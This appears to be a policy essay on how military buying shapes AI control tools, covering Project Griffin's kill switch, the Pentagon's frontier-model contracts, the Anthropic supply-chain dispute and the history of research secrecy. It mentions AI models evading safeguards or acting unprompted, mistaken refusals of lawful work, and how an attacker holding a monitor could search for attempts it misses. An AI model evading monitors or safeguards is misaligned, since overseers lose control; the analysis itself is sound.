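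The Army's Project Griffin shows what a military buyer might demand of agents. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, reports that the Army wants agents to watch its networks and respond to attacks faster than people can. The Army's request includes these controls:

- a complete, automatic record of every action
- adjustable "confidence thresholds" that determine which responses an agent may make
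- a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds
- an "undo" function for commands the agents have given to security software

Officials cited the attack on Hugging Face as a warning. They worried that enemies could take over badly protected agents, and about how much the agents would cost to run. An undo function might reconnect a computer that an agent had wrongly cut off, but it could not recover the time a unit had lost. In August 2026, Griffin was still a search for a pilot project. The Army was asking for controls as features of an agent, and it had not yet bought the agent or the controls.

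In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that the CIA helped set up in 1999, is harder to assess because it does not announce all its investments. Its research arm has published audits of AI systems, including a deepfake detector in 2021 and an early language model in 2022. These audits show an interest in testing but are not evidence that the intelligence agencies use the results.

The Pentagon has bought AI models much more eagerly than tools to control them. In July 2025 it awarded four frontier developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. That ceiling is more than fifty times Kitware's award for testing AI. The Pentagon opened its own AI platform that December, and officials told German that more than a million people had since signed on.

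### Britain, NATO and China

In Britain, a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, has led this work. In 2024 it publicly released Inspect, its software for testing models. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced that November, includes GCHQ, Ministry of Defence scientists and universities. The laboratory started with £8.22 million, a small part of the institute's annual spending. The ministry also published rules in 2024 on making its AI "dependable", which require project teams to consider testing and human responsibility. These rules could create a market for control tools if officials enforce them, but they do not commit the ministry to buying any.

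NATO also began with principles. In its 2021 strategy, it said that military AI should be reliable, traceable and governable, which means, among other things, that people can switch it off. It set up a review board in 2022 to work on a certification standard, but its revised 2024 strategy still listed a shared testing system as something to build. In 2025 NATO bought an AI-assisted command system from the American company Palantir, so its large purchase, like Washington's, was of a system that uses AI rather than a tool for controlling it.

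Chinese military buying is less visible. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University studied 343 AI contracts from 2020. Their main categories included autonomous vehicles, surveillance and maintenance, but not the control or testing of AI. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese military writers in 2024 and found repeated concern about untrustworthy systems and inadequate testing. China's armed forces may be buying control tools in secret or building their own, so the lack of public contracts is weak evidence that they have none.

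### Who came first

The table compares early public examples. Secret programmes could be older, and companies do not announce everything they use internally.

| Kind of tool | Early defence programme or purchase | Early work by developers or commercial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's decisions | DARPA's Explainable AI, 2016 | Google's images of what a classifier had learned to detect, 2015 |
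| Resisting deceptive inputs | GARD, 2019 | CleverHans, a test library co-written at OpenAI, 2016 |
| Detecting planted faults | TrojAI, 2019 | IBM's method for finding poisoned training data, 2018 |
| Monitoring models in use | The Navy's mine-hunting project, by 2023 | Amazon's Model Monitor, 2019 |
| Red-teaming language models | The Pentagon AI office's medical trial, 2024 | DeepMind and Anthropic, 2022 |
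| Containing AI agents | Project Griffin, 2026 (request only) | OpenAI's isolated environment for code that ChatGPT runs, 2023 |

Companies came first in every row, by one to four years. The comparison is a little unfair to the research agencies, which often worked on harder problems. TrojAI's detectors, for example, had to work without the training data that IBM's method needed. Defence agencies also funded blind tests on a scale that companies had little reason to pay for. But there has so far been no equivalent of the Air Force's orders for integrated circuits, and developers would build monitors and sandboxes even if the Pentagon bought none.

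Defence demand also leaves some safety problems uncovered. In AI Forge, control means getting a system to carry out human intent reliably, and the human is usually the operator. None of the fifteen challenges is mainly about stopping an authorised user from doing harm, such as a chemist who asks a model for help with a poison, and none deals with chatbots that manipulate lonely customers. A military buyer has little reason to pay for tools that address either problem, so these will depend on civilian regulators, developers and bodies like the AI Security Institute.

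### Cuts to independent testing

The strongest evidence against the Pentagon being a keen early adopter is that it has cut its own testing office. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office checks whether new equipment, including equipment that uses AI, works in realistic conditions, and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its use of contractors. Hegseth said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year.

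The armed services still run their own tests, and some of the lost work may well have been redundant. But a service that has promised to field a system quickly has a reason to pass it. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 added to that pressure by telling the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment (an AI system's failure to do what people intend). Officials who follow that instruction will prefer a kill switch they can install quickly to a test that might delay a system by a year.

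## How do purchase terms decide which safeguards get built?

A buyer can specify a product in detail, or describe a need and let suppliers propose ways to meet it. A contract can also settle who may change the product after delivery, who sees the records of its use and who may switch it off. These terms matter a great deal for AI control tools because they help determine whom the safeguards restrict.

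### What the Air Force learned from open competitions

The best evidence that the form of a contract changes what companies invent comes from a US Air Force programme that pays small firms to do research. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of competition in the programme. In Conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018 it also ran Open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. An Open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, while a Conventional award paid $150,000 for nine months.

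The researchers focused on firms near the cutoff for winning, because better firms are more likely to win and comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading. Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many won. A firm just above the cutoff should be about as good as one just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before, and the researchers followed them until early 2023.

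They estimated β₁, the effect of winning a Conventional award, and β₂, the extra effect if the award was Open. For a firm's chance of later getting a military contract outside the programme, the result in percentage points was

β₁ + β₂ = −8.6 + 20.0 = 11.4

About one firm in six in the sample got such a contract, so 11.4 points is a large increase. The Conventional figure of −8.6 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An Open award also raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and its chance of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. A Conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, though it seemed to make firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme. The evidence for this last effect was weak.

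Among 507 firms that had applied to both Open and Conventional competitions, an Open award still raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. The difference therefore does not seem to come only from Open competitions attracting younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley. Winners of the less specific Conventional competitions also patented more than winners of the very specific ones.

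The estimates have wide margins of error and apply most directly to firms near the cutoff. All the awards were small and unclassified. A later contract shows that the military bought something from the firm, but not necessarily the technology it had proposed. Two of the four researchers also had ties to the buyer. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served the Defense Department as an unpaid government employee during the research.

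Even so, the study is a good argument for keeping calls for AI control tools broad while nobody knows what the best ones look like. Officials who specify a monitor in detail today may get that monitor and miss a better idea. But firms propose what they hope to sell, and they have little reason to propose a tool that would restrict their customer.

### The frontier-model contracts

The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were also fairly open-ended. The Pentagon's AI office asked the companies to develop AI agents for "a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, the contracts were two-year "other transaction agreements", a form that avoids most ordinary procurement rules. The office did not fully explain to DefenseScoop whether or how it had checked the models'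 safety before awarding the contracts. Anthropic advertised its "strict usage policies" as one reason its model, Claude, was suitable for national security work.

The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that all four agreements provide for an exchange of information between the company and the military. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company's engineers work inside combat commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks.

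One document described special "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. Developers train models to refuse some requests; the public version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to rank targets for drone strikes. OpenAI says that the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the phrase about refusal rates. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation hours after the site contacted OpenAI, and later said that it was not the final version.

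Even as a draft, the document shows what the buyer wanted. A military planner has good reason to see a refusal as a malfunction, since a model that will not discuss air strikes is little use for planning them. But a model that rarely refuses is also more useful to an intruder with a stolen login, or to an officer who has given an unlawful order.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for "any lawful governmental purpose", according to GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

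### OpenAI's clauses and who can enforce them

OpenAI has published more of its contract than its competitors have. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name for itself, quotes the main clauses and describes the company's own safeguards. The table shows who can enforce each one.

| Term | What it restricts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | Illegal uses | Government lawyers at first, then Congress or the courts if they learn of a problem |
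| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons, or make other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human | Uses that government rules already restrict | The Pentagon, which writes many of the rules |
| Autonomous systems must pass rigorous tests before deployment | Use of untested systems | Pentagon testers |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Surveillance outside existing legal limits | Government lawyers, and courts in cases that reach them |
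| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | Some surveillance that the law might allow | The Pentagon, or OpenAI if it finds out |
| The model runs only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls | Requests that the software recognises as forbidden | OpenAI |
| OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the users | Misuse that the staff notice | OpenAI |

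The weapons clause adds little to existing rules. The Pentagon directive it relies on calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so relaxing them later would not loosen the contract's limits. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the weapons directive, in the sentence about testing, but does not rule out later changes to the other laws. The testing requirement depends on the Pentagon's own testers, and Hegseth has halved the independent office that reviews their work.

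OpenAI and the Pentagon added the clause on domestic surveillance on 2 March, after the original announcement. It covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not protect Americans whose messages the military collects while spying on foreigners. The limit on purchased data is stronger because it covers something American agencies have already done, which is buy location records and similar information without a warrant. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

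OpenAI can enforce its technical safeguards without the Pentagon's permission. Its safety software includes classifiers, programs that sort requests into acceptable and forbidden ones. These may have trouble with a request that looks routine, such as matching names across two lists, when the user does not explain what the lists are for. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that loses its radio link, but it does not stop a model in a data centre from proposing targets to an officer who approves each one in a few seconds.

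OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it, but the company would have to know about the breach. Biddle recalls that a reporter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and Amodei did not know. OpenAI's cleared engineers may learn more than he did, but they could not make a classified operation public.

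### Anthropic's two limits

The armed forces began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February.

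On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Congress wrote the laws behind Hegseth's determination mainly to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems.

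Hegseth used two of these laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that one designation rested on a defence procurement law and the other on a general one. On 26 March, a federal court in California blocked the defence designation while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

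In its final decision in late August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the official justification that the government had by then produced for the ban as a "slim" record. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation, finding "ample support" for the view that Claude was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the appeals ruling is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

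Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had overturned similar rulings in favour of the government before.

The government also narrowed the designation's scope in court. Hegseth had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, government lawyers conceded that contractors could still use Claude for their other customers. Under the defence designation, they could also use it as a tool for writing military software.

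Meanwhile, the Pentagon changed suppliers. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. The transfer included everything on Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps to identify targets. Michael, who had an interest in presenting the change as a success, also said that users preferred the newer ChatGPT models and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

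### Who should have the last word?

The government argues that a supplier must not be able to veto or alter a military system. A commander cannot wait mid-operation while a company decides whether an order fits its policy, and an update could change a model that soldiers have learned to rely on. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Elected officials, unlike company executives, also answer to voters for how a war is conducted. Some critics of military AI share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to decide matters of warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

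The argument that a supplier's control is a security risk has some force even if the supplier means well, because anyone who breaks into the company could use its power to change a model remotely. Juniper's firewalls became vulnerable in this way. But the argument would apply equally to OpenAI, which keeps "full discretion" over the safety software between its model and the military. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's control the day after another company refused the Pentagon's terms.

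Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells, and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere but not to treat a disagreement over terms as a security threat. In its petition, it warns that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

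The Pentagon's quick move to other suppliers supports Anthropic on this point, since it shows that the Pentagon could protect itself by buying elsewhere. But if all the leading developers insisted on the same two limits, the military would have no leading developer left to switch to, and a handful of companies really would be setting national policy.

### Which controls the buyer wants

The Army asked for a kill switch in Project Griffin, which shows that the Pentagon does not object to restraining AI. Michael also wants developers to be careful about what they release to everyone else. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Michael described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a category of "cyber weapons" and said their makers had a responsibility to consider how people might weaponise them.

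Officials want the military to have controls over its own AI systems. They welcome vendor controls on the public but resist vendor controls on the military. In an essay for CEPA, a policy institute, Elly Rostoum writes that Anthropic wants safeguards inside the model, while the government regards these as blunt instruments that interfere with lawful work.

A military buyer with this preference will pay for several useful tools, such as tests of whether a model reliably carries out its orders, protection against theft and sabotage, and logs that it can keep on its own machines. It may also pay for monitors that work with any company's model. Michael called the Pentagon's dependence on a single model a mistake and now wants several. An army that switches between models will not want to replace its monitoring each time. Banks and hospitals that use more than one model have the same need, so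 such monitors could find a civilian market more easily than A1 computers did.

The same buyer has little use for refusals that an authorised user can't override, a monitor that reports misuse to the vendor, or a switch that lets the vendor suspend the service. It might pay to have these removed. The developer would then have to maintain a separate version for the military, as the proposed "Mission Models" would have been, and its safety researchers might spend their time making a model more compliant.

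Logs cannot fully replace these safeguards, because the buyer controls the logs. If a commander orders an illegal search of Americans' messages, an audit log might expose the commander later, provided an inspector gets to read it and nobody has deleted the entry. A model that refuses could stop the search beforehand, but it might also refuse a lawful search that it misunderstood. Neither side in the Anthropic dispute has published figures on how often military users meet mistaken refusals, which would help show how much the safeguard hinders lawful work.

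Military demand probably won't lead large developers to remove refusals from their consumer products, because they have far more civilian customers than military ones. A small company that depends on defence contracts is in a weaker position to resist. OpenAI's agreement shows that the Pentagon will tolerate some vendor-run controls, at least when the vendor accepts the "all lawful purposes" clause. It is not publicly known what happens if OpenAI's software blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful, though the redacted section on oversight may cover this.

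### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has concentrated on protecting AI systems from outsiders and disloyal employees. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, it told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers and write them into its purchasing rules. The requirements must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and model theft.

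Several proposals would go further. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write a security "playbook" for AI developers, which FedScoop describes as focused on cybersecurity. According to MeriTalk, the agency would also have to recommend ways to vet staff and prevent theft or sabotage, and produce an unclassified version for industry. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to help AI companies cooperate against espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, mentions model theft and "distillation", in which a competitor trains a cheap copy on another model's answers.

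A bill from Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, which became public in October 2026, covers the behaviour of the models as well. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, lists its main requirements:

- Companies would tell the Pentagon about their security practices and about who can reach their models' internal numbers.
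- They would disclose break-ins and sabotage, and also cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted on its own without prompting.
- They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them.
- They would report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of establishing that the problem was material.
- They would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

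The duty to report misbehaviour could be valuable, because it would give a powerful customer regular evidence of failures that developers might prefer to keep quiet. It might also persuade developers to build better monitors. But the deadlines start only when a company discovers a problem, so they would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face any sooner. A company could also have less to report by monitoring its models less, unless the Pentagon set a minimum standard for monitoring.

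Much would depend on enforcement. In the 1980s, Pentagon buyers repeatedly waived their own security requirements, and officials in a hurry to field AI could do the same. The NSA's deadlines for quantum-resistant algorithms should be harder to ignore, since an inspector can easily check whether a router uses the right algorithm. Inspectors have no comparably simple way to check whether a company has disclosed every time a model misbehaved.

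The reporting duties that Vincent describes all require companies to inform the Pentagon. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the Pentagon itself to disclose information. Her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent in July, complained that the department had expanded its use of AI without releasing any meaningful information about the safeguards in its contracts.

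## What does secrecy do to research?

The harm secrecy does to research is hard to measure, because nobody can observe the work that other people would have done with a hidden result. But researchers can estimate it when outsiders make the same discovery independently or when the government lifts the secrecy on a known date.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s, the armed forces had great trouble managing the secret keys for their ciphers. Two people had to share a key before they could exchange a message, and specialists assumed that no system could avoid this. James Ellis, who worked in the part of GCHQ that protects British communications, changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* describes the report's idea for secure telephone calls. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line to drown out the speech for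 an eavesdropper, then subtracts it. The callers need no shared secret because the recipient takes part in the scrambling.

In January 1970 Ellis proved that encrypted messages could work this way in principle, though his proof used impossibly large tables. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and openly sends their product, *n*. The sender turns a message *M* into

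C = Mⁿ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by *n*. The recipient finds a number *a* such that *ap* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q − 1, and a number *b* such that *bq* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p − 1. Then

M mod q = Cᵃ mod q

M mod p = Cᵇ mod p

and these two remainders determine *M*. If *p* is 5 and *q* is 7, for example, *n* is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Here *a* is 5 and *b* is 3. Both 18⁵ divided by 7 and 18³ divided by 5 leave a remainder of 2, and the only number below 35 that fits both is 2. An eavesdropper who knows only *n* would have to find its prime factors, which is impractical on ordinary computers if the primes are hundreds of digits long.

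Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. They publicly choose a number *x* and a large modulus to use in all the calculations. One person picks a secret number *s* and sends xˢ, the other picks *t* and sends xᵗ, and each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number. Both end up with xˢᵗ, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute from the two messages.

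| Discovery | Report inside GCHQ | Open publication |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

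The last row understates GCHQ's lead, since Ellis says that Williamson thought of the method long before writing that report.

GCHQ seems to have done little with its lead. In December 1977 Ellis wrote in an internal paper that the agency was considering applications, and that many people feared an impostor could pose as the recipient. Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures, which help with that problem. A Department of Defense profile of Diffie describes public-key cryptography and digital signatures as the foundation of most security protocols regularly used on the internet. Outsiders also explored ideas that GCHQ had missed, including an early design by Ralph Merkle and Hellman that turned out to be weak.

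GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). Times Higher Education reported in *Going to war over prime numbers* that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

If GCHQ had published Cocks's method at once, everyone else would have had it more than three years earlier. That probably would not have changed commerce much, because few businesses in 1973 had computers that could use it. Slow computers may also explain why GCHQ made so little progress with it. GCHQ may have had applications that remain secret, since Ellis declined to discuss any specific ones. But when only a few people know about a method, only they can find uses for it or solve its problems.

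### Attempts to restrain academic cryptographers

The US government tried to control research that was already public. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that talks at its conferences could break export laws. The government could treat a talk as an export if foreigners might hear it. The National Research Council describes the warning as unofficial. Hellman and his Stanford colleagues consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead with their presentation.

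The NSA also obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order was later lifted. In 1980, after Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant, the NSA offered to take over all of the foundation's funding of unclassified cryptographic research. This would have let the agency review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both bodies should continue to fund the field.

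Voluntary review caused less conflict. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which recommended a two-year experiment in which researchers would send the agency their papers before publication. The scheme began in 1980 and was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council reported that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. The report does not give the number of papers reviewed, and researchers who expected an objection could publish without asking, so it is hard to tell whether the NSA was lenient or saw few papers that worried it.

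A request could also fail after an author's employer had agreed to it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Merkle on two new ciphers, and Xerox complied. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, got a copy and posted it on the internet.

Export law was harder to ignore, because breaking it was a crime. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel J. Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into a cipher. The rules restricted exports of ciphers but not of hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. In 1994 the department allowed the export of a printed cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the same code.

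Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was a form of speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed by 2–1, but the court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules to let people post freely available source code online if they notified officials. The case ended in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining restrictions against him. Bernstein had won most of what he wanted in practice, but no final appeals ruling bound the government in later disputes.

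### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The best measurements of the harm secrecy does to research come from patents. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an application secret, and anyone who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. An order suspended the application, and the inventor could not appeal. Officials issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, and cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. The orders covered 45 per cent of the cryptography applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents.

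*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that the government had made secret. The table shows how raising that share from zero to 100 per cent changed a firm's chance of filing any patent in the same field after the war. The figures are in percentage points, relative to 1930–34.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
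|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No contract with the main wartime research agency | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |

Secrecy had no clear effect on firms that had contracts with the research agency. These firms had a government customer, and they could ask for permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. A firm without such a customer could not sell its invention or safely describe it. National Cash Register risked losing its patent rights in Britain because the American secrecy order kept it from pursuing its application there.

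Gross also used citations to measure how often later inventors built on the secret work. Officials tended to choose important inventions, which attract more citations anyway, so he compared patents that had been secret for different lengths of time. Nearly all the orders ended together, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 was secret for only a few months. He compared each group with other patents of the same year and type. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the secret one, which suggests that the orders delayed or prevented one generation of follow-up work but did not permanently suppress the ideas.

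Secrecy also kept inventions from spreading, as officials wanted. Gross traced new technical words that first appeared in patent titles and found that words from secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945.

Fewer patents do not necessarily mean fewer inventions, since a firm that had received secrecy orders might have stopped applying and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms can make that switch more easily and the effect was strongest among small ones. Patents also did not list citations until 1947, so the data omit the earliest follow-up work. The total effect on American invention is unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

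### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the system in peacetime. Its secrecy orders last one year but can be renewed, and they can be appealed. The interested agency makes the main decision, because the Patent Office must issue an order if the agency's head concludes that publication would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025).

Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the effect of a current secrecy order is hard to measure. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) therefore examines the older patents that the secret inventions had built on. If secrecy interrupts a line of research, fewer people should build on those older patents too. The study matched 505 of them with 1,244 similar patents that had received exactly as many citations up to the date of the order. The secrecy orders had lasted at least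 three years and covered applications filed between 1982 and 2000.

While the orders were in force, the older patents that the secret inventions built on received 1.35 fewer citations, a 41 per cent reduction from an average of 3.31. The estimated reduction was 29 per cent in a statistical model better suited to counts. The gap did not close in the five years after the orders ended. Orders lasting less than a year had no clear effect, as expected, because patents in that period stayed unpublished until they were granted anyway.

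The reduction was again greater outside the defence industry. Relative to each group's average, citations from Pentagon research contractors fell by about 27 per cent, and those from everyone else by about 72 per cent. Both studies therefore suggest that secrecy reduces the total amount of research and shifts it towards firms that already work for the government.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues could study only secrecy orders that the government had later lifted, and the inventions that remain secret may differ from those. Even after matching, the two groups of older patents could still differ in some hidden way.

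The number of secrecy orders has been rising. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, most of them at the request of the Navy and Air Force, compared with 125 the year before. By the end of fiscal 2025 the total had reached 6,543, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders. The early 1990s peak was 6,193, according to Inventors Digest.

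From 2005 to 2015, the patent office issued about one secrecy order for every 5,000 applications, far fewer than during the war. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that most orders cover inventions developed with government involvement. The mildest kind of order only prohibits export, and at least 145 of the new orders in 2024 were of that kind. But the criteria for imposing an order are not public, so an inventor outside the government has little way to predict one.

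### The case for keeping methods secret

Ellis gives the traditional argument for secrecy. Most scientists want to publish first, because a discovery is valuable only if other people learn of it, but a cryptographer's work is more valuable the less adversaries know about it. Ellis accepts that research needs criticism, and expects a closed community of specialists to provide enough of it.

The argument for secrecy is strongest when it protects a source. If a government learns that a foreign agency can read its messages, it will change its cipher, and the agency may need years to break the new one. Outside researchers lose very little when the agency hides its success, because they mostly miss a fact about one target.

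Secrecy about a general method is harder to justify, because it also keeps the method from friendly researchers and lasts only until someone else discovers it. GCHQ could keep public-key cryptography from its enemies for a few years at most. After 1977 anyone could read about it, so the agency's next twenty years of silence could have protected only details such as how it used the method. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis kept the attack hidden for longer, but it also left civilian designers elsewhere building ciphers that were vulnerable to it.

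Outsiders can also reassemble a secret from public information. American law treats data on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is produced, even if a private citizen produces it. In 1979 a court used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that drew on public sources to describe the hydrogen bomb. The court lifted the ban after a newspaper published similar information.

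In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security. The patent studies support the claim about research but do not test the claim about security, since neither measured what an enemy would have gained from seeing the inventions.

### Does a provably secure system need secrecy?

Computer-security researchers had a more specific objection to secrecy. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote George Jelen, an NSA officer, who wrote in 1985 that if a system could be proved impenetrable, "there would appear to be nothing gained from secrecy". An enemy who studied the design would learn only that no attack could work.

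Cryptographers at the NSA had good reason to keep even general descriptions of their encryption machines secret. They could usually show only that an enemy was very unlikely to break a cipher, and a description might improve the enemy's chances. Cryptographers outside the agency mostly followed a rule from the 1880s that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The owner of a leaked key can replace it in minutes, but replacing a machine that thousands of people use may take years.

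Jelen's argument fails when the proof leaves something out. The secure computers of the 1980s still had covert channels and relied on programs exempt from the kernel's rules, so a published list of their weaknesses would have helped a spy. Keeping such details secret can give engineers time to fix a known fault, but it also means fewer people are looking for unknown ones, as happened with the verification tools that the government put under export control.

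Most AI control tools have not been proven to withstand an attacker who has a copy of them. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of an agent's attempts to steal passwords will miss some, and an attacker with a copy of the monitor can search privately for attempts it misses. A developer therefore has a reason to keep the monitor's exact settings secret, but can still publish the method, let outsiders measure how often it fails, and change the settings if they leak.

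## What happens when tests of AI models are classified?

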